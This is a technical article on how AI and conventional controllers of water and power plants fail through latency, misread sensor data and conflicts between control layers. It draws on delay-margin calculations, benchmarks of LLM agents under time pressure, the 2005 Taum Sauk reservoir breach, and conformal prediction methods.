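Most loops are more complicated than a tank, but engineers can find their limits in a similar way. Imagine an oscillation that travels once round the loop, from the process through the sensor and controller and back. At one particular frequency it returns at its original size. This is the crossover frequency, ωc. The phase margin, φ, is the extra lag at that frequency that would make the correction reinforce the oscillation instead of opposing it. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians, so the extra latency the loop can bear is

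delay margin = φ / ωc

A loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians, and a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second has a delay margin of about 0.52 seconds. For the reservoir, φ is π/2 and ωc is K, which gives 15.7 minutes again. A faster loop has a higher crossover frequency and so tolerates less delay. An AI controller that outperforms the old one by reacting more sharply may therefore be easier to destabilise.

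The formula needs care because some loops have several crossover frequencies and others have none, as Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and Torresan (2025) point out in *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability*. Their example with two crossovers is stable at a delay of 0.1 seconds, unstable at 0.2 and stable again at 1 second. Testing it only without delay and at 1 second would miss the instability.

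Communication delays in real plants are long enough to affect stability. For five solar and wind farms on the French grid, Ghimire and colleagues list delays of 9 to 750 milliseconds between the farm's main controller and its inverters, the devices that feed power into the grid. They cite other work reporting typical delays near half a second and a maximum of 10 seconds. In their simulation of a 900-megavolt-ampere plant, the power control was stable but poorly damped with a delay of 20 milliseconds and unstable at 40. Earlier investigations found that communication delay helped explain oscillations at a Texas wind farm and a solar plant.

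A long interval between decisions can be less destabilizing than a constant delay of the same length. Suppose the reservoir controller takes a fresh reading every 18 minutes and holds its correction until the next one. Each decision multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.8, so the level overshoots each time but the error shrinks. With a constant delay of 18 minutes, the error would grow. Ghimire and colleagues found the same difference in their example. The usual approximation, which treats the interval as a delay, predicted instability with readings every 0.2 seconds, but the system was stable.

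### Constant delay, jitter, lost data and stale commands

So far the delay has been constant. In a real network it varies (engineers call this variation jitter), and some messages never arrive. A command may also be stale, meaning it reaches the actuator after the situation that called for it has passed.

Losing an occasional message does little harm if the equipment keeps using the last value it received. *Experimental Characterisation of Distributed Reactive Power Sharing under Communication-Induced Stress* (2026) reports a test of this on laboratory inverters that exchanged messages five times a second. Losing 3% of the messages had no noticeable effect, but delay mattered much more. With delays of up to 90 milliseconds, the inverters shared their load properly at every gain tested. At 100 milliseconds, the lowest gain still worked, though slowly, while a gain three times as high made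 the system oscillate.

Unlike scattered losses, a long outage can make the reservoir overflow. If the pumps hold their last speed while inflow exceeds outflow by 100 litres a second, the level rises from 4 metres to overflowing in 2 hours and 47 minutes, which is shorter than the outages HMS Networks calls "normal".

Jitter, or variation in delay, seems to be especially hard on learned policies. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) compared fixed delays with varying delays based on measurements from 5G equipment. A standard RL policy lost 35 to 45% of its reward on average under fixed delay and 80% under varying delay. The varying delays may also have been longer at times, so jitter may not explain the whole gap. But a policy that can learn to compensate for a constant lag cannot do so when the lag keeps changing.

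A stale command can do the most damage in a single event. Suppose the tank is at 3.2 metres and the AI controller orders a second pump to start, but the radio link fails before the order gets through. Operators fill the tank by hand to 4.8 metres. Three hours later the link recovers, the queued order arrives and the pump starts. Water now enters the tank 100 litres a second faster than it leaves, and the tank overflows after 33 minutes.

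No experiment above compares all four problems in one plant, so any ranking is a judgement. For a conventional loop, the size of the total delay relative to the delay margin matters most, and scattered losses matter least. For a learned policy, jitter is probably worse than a constant delay of similar size. Stale commands are rare, but the harm they can do has no natural limit, because the plant may have changed completely since they were issued.

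An old reading is less dangerous if the controller also has the reading's age, because it can then allow for the delay. Without the age, the controller misreads it, as with the lost radio link.

### What delay does to reinforcement learning

Standard RL assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and the chosen action contain everything needed to predict what happens next, so the policy can ignore the past. Delay breaks this assumption because the right action also depends on what the controller has done since the latest reading. Suppose the latest level reading is 3.5 metres and ten minutes old. The controller should probably wait if it has started two pumps since then, but it should probably act if it has started none.

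The standard repair is to add the pending actions to the state. With a delay of Δ steps, the policy receives

x(t) = (s(t − Δ), a(t − Δ), …, a(t − 1))

The augmented state is the last observed state followed by every action taken since. It restores the Markov property because it contains all the available information about the present. But the number of possible states grows from |S| to |S| × |A|^Δ, where Δ is the delay in steps. A reservoir with 100 distinguishable levels and three pump settings has 100 states. With a ten-step delay it has 5.9 million, and the agent must experience enough of them to learn what to do.

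This is less of a problem for model predictive control. *Chance-constrained Stochastic MPC of Astlingen Urban Drainage Benchmark Network* (2020) represents water still travelling through the sewers as a chain of one-step delays, adding one variable per step. Because the model is a set of equations, the controller does not have to learn separately what happens for every combination of values.

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) tests each approach on six simulated control tasks. The table shows the average total reward (return) for one of them, a one-legged hopping robot. Without delay, the same basic algorithm scored 2,435.

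| Delay in steps | Ignores the delay | Predicts the present state | Adds pending actions | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 | 1,537 | 2,231 | 2,510 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,403 | 1,003 | 2,375 |
| 20 | 28 | 596 | 299 | 1,819 |

Ignoring even a short delay led to very poor performance. Adding the pending actions to the state worked well with a delay of 5 steps but badly with 20. The scores are averages over a million steps of training, so both slow learning and poor final performance lower them, and a larger state space would slow learning.

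Lee and colleagues use the fact that many histories lead to the same present state. Running a pump and then resting it leaves the tank at about the same level as resting it and then running it, so the agent does not need to learn the two cases separately. If the process has no randomness, merging such cases brings the number of states back to |S| or fewer. In practice, the researchers align old records with when events happened, train a policy on them as if there had been no delay, and use that policy to guide the one that must act under delay.

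All of this assumes a fixed delay. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) explains why a list of past actions is not enough when delays vary. Readings can arrive out of order, several at once or not at all, so the agent also has to allow for readings still on their way. This matters for water companies that store readings at a pumping station during an outage and send them later, as HMS Networks recommends. The stored readings fill gaps in the records, but a controller that assumes the last reading to arrive is the most recent could act on an out-of-date water level.

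### The inference time of large models

Large language models are slow to answer, but most tests pause the simulated world until the answer arrives, which hides the delay. Several recent experiments compared how the same models performed when the world was paused and when it kept running.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 180 tasks built from six types of video game, including Snake and Tetris. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a model that only scores a list of permitted actions, took about half a second. When the games paused for GPT-6.1-sol to respond, it did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

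The best of the 13 models took 0.82 seconds to respond, and several faster ones did much worse. But a delay of a fraction of a second could still make a safe move fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the position. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond and the game advanced every 667 milliseconds, so the snake moved down first and then turned left into a deadly obstacle.

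Delay also matters while the model is producing its answer. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that process images and text by having them guide a simulated robot through busy streets. In the hardest setting, the robot arrived on 91% of trips when the simulation paused for each answer and 94% when it kept running, so measuring arrivals alone would have missed nearly all the effects of delay. Without the pauses, collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip, and the share of trips completed without any safety violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. About 84% of the collisions happened while the robot was waiting for an answer.

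Xu and colleagues found that raising the models' reasoning effort above the default increased collisions overall. Collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions during waiting rose from 34.3 to 56.1. For Anthropic's Fable, going from medium to higher effort raised the response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, but progress per decision only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

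Stronger models may lose less performance to delay. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 changing tasks with the world paused and 17 with it running. That loss of about a quarter is much smaller than the collapse in the video games, though the tasks were different.

Most waterworks change more slowly than games and crowded pavements. Whether a model is fast enough for a plant depends on how its response time compares with the plant's delay margin. A 19-second response is about 36 times the 0.52-second margin in the earlier example, so the model is far too slow for such a loop. The same response takes only 2% of the reservoir's 15.7-minute margin. But an agent often calls its model many times before it acts. Thirty consecutive calls at 19 seconds each take nine and a half minutes, which is most of the reservoir's margin, and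 the gauge, radio and pump add further delay.

### Remedies, and what happens when the delay is misjudged

Engineers can compensate for a known delay by predicting the present. A Smith predictor, the classic version, takes the old reading and adds the calculated effect of every command sent since. For the reservoir:

estimated level now = level τ̂ minutes ago + effect of the commands since then

Here τ̂ is the delay the designer assumed. With the true delay τ, the equation for s becomes

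s + K (1 + e^(−sτ) − e^(−sτ̂)) = 0

If the assumption is right, the two exponentials cancel and s = −K, as if there were no delay. The designer can then use a much higher gain. Suppose the delay is 20 minutes and K is 0.5 per minute. A controller with that gain is stable with perfect prediction, but without prediction it would be unstable at any delay longer than 3.1 minutes.

But if the true delay falls below about 17 minutes or rises above about 23, the oscillations grow. The controller still has a margin of only about 3 minutes, which now applies to the error in the assumed delay. A rerouted network connection or slower-moving water in a canal could add that much. The gentler controller, with K at 0.1, would tolerate a much larger error. It is therefore safer to use prediction to steady an existing loop than to justify a faster one.

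Learned predictors also accumulate errors, because each step of prediction starts from the last one. This is a likely reason the predicting agent's score in Lee and colleagues' experiment fell from 1,537 to 596 as the delay grew.

The sender can time-stamp each command so that the receiver can discard any that are too old. With a ten-minute limit, the receiver would have discarded the order to start the second pump. If the limit is too short, though, a moderate rise in latency makes the receiver reject every command, and the plant loses its controller just because the network is busy. The check also depends on accurate clocks. If the receiver's clock is 30 seconds slow, it accepts commands up to 30 seconds past the limit. *Time*, a technical note on IEC 61850, explains that the time stamp in a substation message records when the sender registered a change of status. At best, the stamp gives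 a general idea of the network's delay, and it leaves out other parts of the latency.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) avoids the clock problem by measuring the whole round trip with one clock, next to the equipment. Because the agent cannot know how long its command will take to arrive, it sends a table of actions with one row for each possible delay, and the equipment uses the row that matches the actual delay. The later entries in each row cover the following steps in case no new message arrives. The receiver discards messages that arrive out of order or later than the last row allows for.

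Wikman and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using delays they had recorded over WiFi in their university library. On the humanoid robot, their agent scored 5,606 and the next best method scored 2,867. Some rival methods had to treat every delay as the longest possible, which is safe but slow. When the researchers gave those rivals a shorter limit that the delays occasionally exceeded, some improved, while others got worse or behaved unexpectedly. Across all the limits they tried, their method came first in 15 of 25 tests. It assumes that delays change gradually, so its predictions are less accurate when latency suddenly jumps.

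Another approach is to put a small, fast model under a large, slow one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three games that kept running whether or not the agent had answered. The score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 out of 1 when it had plenty of time to 0.05 when it had little, because it followed plans made for a situation that had passed. A fast agent kept up but did badly on hard problems. When both ran together, with the fast model reading the slow one's unfinished reasoning, the score fell less under time pressure, from 0.90 to 0.58.

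That is a big improvement, but the combined agent still lost a third of its score. The fast model needs enough time to finish its own answer, so the designer has to estimate its latency correctly too. A reasoning model that was cut off at the deadline scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that answers without long reasoning. Most of the truncated answers contained no usable action. Combining the two models also creates a new risk of conflict between layers when the slow model plans from old readings.

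The slow model can instead do its work in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised its average from 13.51 to 24.19 without calling the slow model during play. Xu and colleagues trained a small model for the street robot with a fixed 3-second delay. It had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the same model without training. They tested it with the same 3-second delay, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with a 6-second delay. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes training language-model agents against a running clock and gradually increasing the time pressure, which might make them less dependent on a particular delay.

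When the link fails, control has to be local, which avoids the network delay but leaves the controller with less information. *Hyperscale Data Centers as Wide-Area Damping Actuators for Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2026) measures the effect in a simulated grid, where data centres vary their power use to reduce oscillations between two regions. With measurements from both regions, the controller raised the damping of those oscillations from 3.4% to 6.0%. A controller that used only local frequency could match this, but needed about twice the power.

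The remote measurements lose their advantage as they get older. When a data centre adjusted its power use by changing the speed of its chips, remote control was no better than no control once the measurement delay reached 443 milliseconds. With a slower-acting battery, this limit was 374 milliseconds. The system therefore has to switch to local control before the delay reaches the limit for the equipment it is using. Switching at 400 milliseconds would be soon enough for the chips but too late for the battery. The system can switch in time only if it measures the delay correctly.

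## Misreading: acting on a false picture of the plant

A controller that responds in time can still do harm if it misreads the plant. Misreading means that an error in the controller's estimate of the plant's state changes the action it chooses. If a gauge reads 20 centimetres low when the reservoir is at 4 metres, the error may not matter, because the controller would leave the pumps alone either way. At 4.9 metres, the same error makes the controller overfill the reservoir.

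### How a Kalman filter weighs a reading

The simple estimator described earlier moves a fixed fraction L of the way from its prediction to each new reading. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator since the 1960s, calculates that fraction, called the gain, from the variances (average squared errors) of the prediction and the sensor:

gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

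variance of the estimate = (1 − gain) × prediction variance

Suppose a model predicts a flow of 10 litres a second in a water main, with a variance of 4. A meter with a variance of 1 reads 14. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2. Its variance is 0.8, lower than that of either the prediction or the meter alone.

Now suppose that the meter is worse than its data sheet states, with a true variance of 16. The right gain is 4/20, and the right estimate is 10.8. But the filter still produces 13.2, because somebody entered a variance of 1. The true variance of that estimate is

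0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4

The filter reports a variance of 0.8, so the true variance is 13 times as large. The filter would have been more accurate without the meter, since the prediction alone had a variance of 4. An estimator is overconfident when the uncertainty it reports is smaller than its actual error. This is dangerous because engineers often base safety margins on the reported uncertainty. Here, a margin of three standard deviations would be 2.7 litres a second, when it should be 9.7.

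The opposite mistake, treating a good meter as a poor one, does less harm. If somebody enters a variance of 16 for a good meter, the true variance of the resulting estimate is 2.6, which is still lower than that of the prediction alone.

A filter can also understate its uncertainty when the meter is good. If its model treats the flow as constant, the reported variance shrinks with every reading, and after 100 readings the gain is about 1%. If the main then bursts and the flow jumps by 50 litres a second, the next estimate rises by only about half a litre a second. Engineers prevent this by adding variance at each prediction step to allow for changes the model leaves out.

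### Five sources of misreading

| Source | Example | Would more data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| A failed or drifting sensor | Level sensors come loose from a reservoir wall and read a metre low | Not data from the same sensors; a different kind of instrument would show the error |
| A quantity nobody measures | The town's demand for water rises in a heatwave | Not until somebody installs a meter or finds a way to infer the demand |
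| A wrong model | A worn pump delivers 10% less than the MPC program assumes | Yes, if an engineer refits the model to recent data |
| Distribution shift | A grid agent that trained with every line in service meets a grid with a line out | Only data from the new conditions, which may be rare |
| Data changed by the controller's own actions | A dosing agent cuts the coagulant below any dose in the operators' records | Only data collected under the new policy, until the policy changes again |

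Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an AI system was trained on and those it operates in. It overlaps with a wrong model, but the two can take different work to detect. The worn pump makes the model wrong on every ordinary day, so the error shows up in routine records, but those records reveal little about how the system would perform in a heatwave.

The last source is specific to control. Unlike a weather forecast, a dosing agent's predictions affect what they predict, because they influence the dose, and the dose changes the water that the agent measures next. An agent that improves its policy may therefore make its past data less relevant.

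An attacker can also falsify readings deliberately, and display software can fail too, as control-room alarms did before the North American blackout of 2003.

### Taum Sauk, December 2005

Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage plant in Missouri, pumps water up to a mountain-top reservoir when electricity is cheap and releases it through turbines when demand is high. In 2005 the owner, AmerenUE, controlled the plant remotely. The reservoir had no spillway, so preventing an overflow depended entirely on stopping the pumps in time. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) explains why the upper dam breached. It is the report of the independent panel of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the project's safety.

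In autumn 2004, contractors lined the reservoir with plastic to stop leaks, and AmerenUE replaced the level instruments. Three new pressure sensors hung in plastic pipes on the inside slope. Anchors had held the earlier instruments to the concrete, but the designers did not want to pierce the new liner, so they attached the pipes to steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. Each sensor measured the depth of water above it, so if it rose by a metre, its reading would fall by a metre.

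AmerenUE also replaced the old gauge on the wall, which had sunk by about 30 centimetres as the embankment settled. Operators kept filling to the same reading, but because the new gauge was accurate, the water now stood 30 centimetres higher. This removed a safety margin that nobody knew about.

The flow from the pumps then apparently worked the pipes loose. From August 2005, the level readings became erratic when both pumps ran. On 25 September, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed, workers saw water pouring over the wall. Two days later, staff found the water only 10 centimetres from the top, although the display showed a normal full level. One of the three sensors read 30 centimetres higher than the other two, so staff left it out of the average and added 12 centimetres to the result.

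In early October, staff saw that the pipes had bent. They lowered the automatic stop for the last pump by 60 centimetres, in the words of one e-mail, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". The repair materials had arrived by 23 November, but AmerenUE had trouble booking a diver. A vice president later said managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems*.

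As a backup, AmerenUE had two metal probes near the top of the wall that were meant to stop the pumps if water touched them. To prevent false alarms, an engineer had changed the logic so that both probes had to stay wet for a minute. At some point somebody also raised the probes, and investigators never learned why. The upper probe was then 10 centimetres below the top of the wall at that spot, but the wall had settled unevenly, and 33 of its panels were lower than the probe.

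On the night of 13 December, both pumps were running and the water should have been rising by 3 metres an hour, but the reading stayed level for about 12 minutes. The panel attributed this to the sensors moving upwards as fast as the water. The reading then began to rise again, but it still included the error this movement had added.

The first pump stopped automatically at 4:39 the next morning. At 5:15 an operator stopped the other, just before the automatic limit, as instructed. Water was already going over the wall. The table gives heights relative to the wall's lowest point.

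| Height | What was there |
|---|---|
| 100 cm below | Water level on the operator's display |
| 91 cm below | Automatic stop for the last pump |
| 0 | Lowest point of the wall |
| About 12 cm above | Lower backup probe |
| About 12 to 20 cm above | Highest true water level, by various estimates |
| About 20 cm above | Upper backup probe |

The embankment gave way along more than 200 metres, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that the flood went through a state park, knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children among the five people inside. Nobody died. The plant was out of operation until April 2010.

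The backup probes would probably have worked if they had been mounted at the right height, even with their one-minute delay. The panel estimated from the level data that the water reached the wall's lowest point at around 5:07, about eight minutes before the embankment began to give way. Hendron and colleagues tested the probes and found that they worked in cold and cloudy water. They also found a programming error that would have stopped the probes from shutting down one of the pumps, but that pump was already off.

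Water Power Magazine reports that staff of the state utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for more than two months that the sensors were unreliable. The plant's superintendent told police investigators of feeling pressure from superiors after lowering the water level in October. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* says that nobody was on site at night and that every extra foot of water meant more electricity to sell.

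### What a learned controller would have noticed

The pumps at Taum Sauk followed fixed thresholds and orders from remote operators, with no AI involved. But a learned controller could have used the plant's sensor data, so we can ask which warnings it would have caught.

The clearest sign of a false reading is the 12 minutes without a rise, when a model trained on a year of pumping would have predicted a rise of 60 centimetres. The penstock, the pipe between the reservoir and the plant, had a pressure gauge that also gave the reservoir's level when the water was still. Early in 2005 this gauge had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors, but on the morning of 13 December, the day before the breach, it read 128 centimetres higher than they did.

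Still, rewarding an RL policy for storing cheap energy would not have taught it to compare the two gauges. Its designers would have had to include the penstock gauge in its inputs and give it an action for doubtful readings, such as stopping the pumps. Otherwise, it would have kept filling towards the limit. An agent that kept learning during the autumn might also have come to treat the erratic readings as normal.

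Some crucial facts were not in any data stream. The height of the lowest wall panel was in a surveyor's notes, and the bent pipes were visible only to someone standing at the reservoir. A learned controller connected only to the plant's sensors would have had neither piece of information.

The staff had noticed the problem in September, too. A better detector would have shown them more accurately how large the error had become, but it could not have made the company repair the pipes.

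### A good estimator plus a good controller

Estimation and control seem like separate jobs. One team builds the best possible estimator, another builds the best possible controller for a plant whose state is known exactly, and the estimator's output becomes the controller's input.

This design is provably the best when the process is linear, the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the cost is a sum of squared errors and squared control effort. The optimal controller then combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which treats the estimate as the true state. This combination, called LQG, is also stable if the model is exact.

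The method also had practical advantages. Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design* that it automates the design, handles many inputs and outputs, and was used in the space programme. When the full state is measured, the regulator also tolerates large errors in the model. It stays stable as long as the actuator has more than half its expected effect, with no upper limit. Many engineers hoped the combination would keep some of this tolerance.

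Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved that it need not. The paper asks what margins the combination guarantees, and its whole abstract is "There are none." The counterexample has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, y is the only measurement, and w and v are noise. The number m is the actuator's true effect divided by the effect the designer assumed. The designer assumes m = 1 and calculates the optimal filter and regulator. Their gains turn out to be

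f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator, and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter

where q is the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the process noise w. Writing out the equation for the whole loop's stability shows that the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f d)

With q and σ both at 1, f and d are about 4.24 and the limit is 1.056. The system becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than expected. With q and σ at 100, it becomes unstable if the actuator is just 0.7% stronger. Larger values can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though every part is optimal.

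The regulator is robust only when it receives the true state. The filter estimates part of the state from its model of what each command does. When the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the estimate is wrong, and the next command, which is based on that estimate, adds to the error.

This example is extreme because the process is unstable without control, although Doyle notes that stable processes can have tiny margins too. Engineers can still use LQG, but they have to check the margin of each complete design. They can also improve the margin by designing the filter for more actuator noise than there really is. In a version of the example where all the process noise enters at the actuator, raising its assumed strength from 1 to a million moves the upper limit from 1.08 to 6.05. However, the filter then follows the sensor more closely and passes on more sensor noise.

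The same caution applies when a learned estimator feeds a learned policy, because testing the two networks separately does not show whether they are stable together. The stability margin usually has no formula, so engineers have to vary the strength of the simulated actuators and see when the loop fails.

### Residual tests and cross-checks

A residual is the difference between a reading and its prediction. The Kalman filter also gives the size that residuals should have, so software can test each one:

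score = (reading − prediction)² / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

If the variances are right, the score averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the water-main example, the score is 16/5 = 3.2, which is below the 3.84 threshold, so the bad meter passes. But if the meter's true variance is 16, the scores would average 4, and twenty independent comparisons would almost certainly reveal the fault.

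Residual tests are much weaker against slow drift, because the estimate drifts along with the sensor. Suppose a gauge drifts by 1 millimetre per reading and the estimator has a gain of 0.2. The residual settles at 1/0.2 = 5 millimetres, which is too small to notice among 4-centimetre ripples. After a thousand readings, the gauge is wrong by a metre and the test still hasn't detected the drift.

Detecting sensor drift requires information from outside the sensor. One source is physics, since water that enters a tank must either stay in it or leave. At Taum Sauk, the readings rose less than the inflow implied. The shortfall was only 5 centimetres in any one minute, which waves could hide, but it reached 60 centimetres over the 12 minutes. The check therefore has to keep a running total of the shortfall. Its alarm also has to stay on afterwards, because the readings soon began rising at the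 normal rate again.

A running total accumulates errors. If the flow meter on a 1,000-square-metre reservoir reads 100 litres a second and is 2% off, the calculated level drifts by 17 centimetres a day. A leak or unmeasured demand adds to this. The running total catches sudden errors well, but somebody has to reset it regularly against a level they trust.

A second instrument helps most if it works in a different way. The three sensors at Taum Sauk hung from the same kind of loose support, so agreement between two of them proved little. The penstock gauge was far away and did not depend on those supports. It was less accurate, with a range about four times as wide, but it could still expose an error of more than a metre. A rule that compared the gauges whenever the pumps and turbines were off would not have needed machine learning.

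### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector works without the prediction that a residual test needs. It measures how far the current inputs are from the training data, for example by their distance to the nearest recorded cases. If the distance is too large, it raises an alarm or hands control to a simpler controller. Another way to detect novelty is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

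Hendron and colleagues found that the display at Taum Sauk had reached levels similar to its final one on many earlier days that month, so a detector that checked only the level would not have raised an alarm. Two running pumps were also normal, and so was a level that did not rise, but the combination was abnormal. To detect it, the detector would have needed both the level and the pump status, along with some history.

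A detector cannot respond to a quantity it has no data on. In the earlier heatwave example, only the unmetered demand is unusual at first, and much of the water has gone by the time the level looks unusual too.

Novelty detectors also raise false alarms. A detector that checks the plant every minute and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks will produce about 526 a year. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real problems through. Many new conditions are also harmless, such as a record cold night with low demand. Novelty detectors are therefore better suited to triggering a cautious response, such as smaller changes in the set point, than to shutting a plant down.

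### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's predictions without assuming that the model is right or that its errors follow any particular distribution. Suppose an AI controller predicts the reservoir's level three hours ahead, and an engineer has 99 past predictions together with the levels that followed. The engineer sorts the 99 errors by size. For 90% confidence, the margin is the error at position

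k = (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90

counting from the smallest. If that error is 12 centimetres, the next interval is the prediction plus or minus 12 centimetres. To keep the true level above 3 metres with at least 90% confidence, the controller plans for a predicted level of at least 3.12.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

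The 90% is an average over all conditions. If heatwaves make up a tenth of the hours, the intervals could be right 94% of the time in ordinary weather and only half the time in heatwaves. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each. This should help where the regions match the conditions that matter and each contains enough data.

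Feedback breaks exchangeability in a more basic way. The engineer collects errors under one policy and uses them to choose a margin. The margin changes what the controller does, which changes the states it visits and the errors the model makes there. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a safe system unsafe.

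In their example, a quantity x must stay above zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the real system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the model has the actuator's direction backwards. The old controller always sends u = −0.3, which raises x in the real system, and every run is safe. In 90% of those runs, the model's error stays below 1.34. The designer takes 1.34 as the error margin and builds a new controller that should keep x positive despite errors of that size. The new controller sends large positive commands, which the model predicts will raise x. In every run, these commands push x below zero and the model's error exceeds 1.34.

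Engineers at a real plant would soon notice an actuator that worked backwards, but a milder form of the same problem can occur whenever a cautious controller makes larger corrections than those in its calibration data.

### Repairs for feedback, and their results

The same researchers had already developed a repair for robots and vehicles, in Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The controller starts with a margin large enough to be safe and runs many times under a fixed policy. The designer calculates a new conformal margin q from those runs and then adds an allowance for how much the errors could grow when the policy changes. If q is smaller than the current margin r, the next margin is

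(q + κ r) / (1 + κ)

The factor κ limits how much the errors can change for each unit of change in the margin, and it must be below 1. In a simulation with six small drones, the margin r started at 8 metres. With q at 1.31 and κ at 0.6, the first update reduced it to 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was about 1 metre.

Both papers compared this method with simpler ones. The table shows coverage, the share of runs in which the error stayed within the margin. The target was 90%.

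| Method | Car near a pedestrian (2025) | Maze with 17 obstacles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | Near zero | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate, with no allowance | Near zero at first, then recovers | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate, with the allowance | Held the target | 99.8% |

The repair works in these simulations, although its margin in the maze seems wider than necessary, given the 99.8% result. All three methods avoided every obstacle there, even the simpler ones that had lost their guarantee. On a third task, balancing a pendulum, a single calibration worked well.

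The method would be harder to use in a waterworks. It needs a limit on how sharply the plant responds to a change of policy, and the calculated limit grows exponentially with the length of the run. It also needs many comparable runs under each policy. The maze experiment used 200 per update. If one run is a day of pumping, 200 runs take more than six months, and the days stop being comparable as the seasons change.

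Another approach reuses old data by changing its weight. If the old policy started a second pump in 10% of similar hours and the new one would do so in 30%, each record of such a start counts three times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses such weights to limit the average risk of a new policy. Reweighting can't help with actions the old policy never took, because there are no records of them.

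Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, seek a stronger guarantee than a limit on average risk, which still allows some unlucky calibrations to produce a dangerous policy. They limit the probability that the chosen policy exceeds the risk threshold. Their weights also account for each policy being learned from data that earlier policies gathered. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as data accumulate. In tests on simple decision problems, question answering and the filtering of medical claims, the method kept risk below the target.

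They assume that each new situation is independent of the last. That is reasonable for a series of unrelated questions but false for a reservoir, where this hour's level depends on the last hour's pumping.

Adaptive conformal methods avoid the assumption by widening the margin after a miss and narrowing it after a success. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes them as valid even when conditions change in unknown ways. But they control only the long-run average miss rate. A 10% miss rate over a year allows misses on 36 days, and all of them could fall in one hot summer.

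Every version also has to compare each prediction with the true value, which in a plant comes from an instrument. At Taum Sauk, an engineer would have calibrated the level predictions against the loose sensors. The intervals could have contained the sensor reading 90% of the time while the water stood more than a metre above the reading. Somebody had to check the water against the wall to find that error, as the staff did in September by climbing onto their vehicle.

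## Conflict between control layers

A controller can act in time and with accurate information about the plant, and still do harm because another controller is acting on the same plant. In the earlier reservoir example, the scheduler banned evening pumping on the assumption that the tank would be nearly full, while the AI controller kept the tank at 4 metres to save money. The water then fell below the level reserved for fighting fires.

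A layer conflict is a hazard that two or more control layers create together, even though each layer's commands are reasonable on their own. It takes five forms.

| Form | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| A plan the process cannot carry out | The plan bans pumping for four hours, but the tank holds too little water to last that long |
| A plan that has gone stale | The plan allows for a factory's demand, but the factory shut down an hour ago |
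| Two layers moving the same quantity | The level is 10 centimetres low, and the scheduler and the level controller each correct for all of it |
| Different objectives | One program empties the tank while electricity is expensive, and another fills it in case of fire |
| Unclear authority | An operator starts a pump by hand, the AI controller stops it, and no rule settles whose command stands |

On a power grid, the faster layers often mask an unworkable plan. If the planned generation falls short of demand, the governors make up the difference from reserve that operators keep for faults. Customers notice nothing, and the planner may not detect the error.

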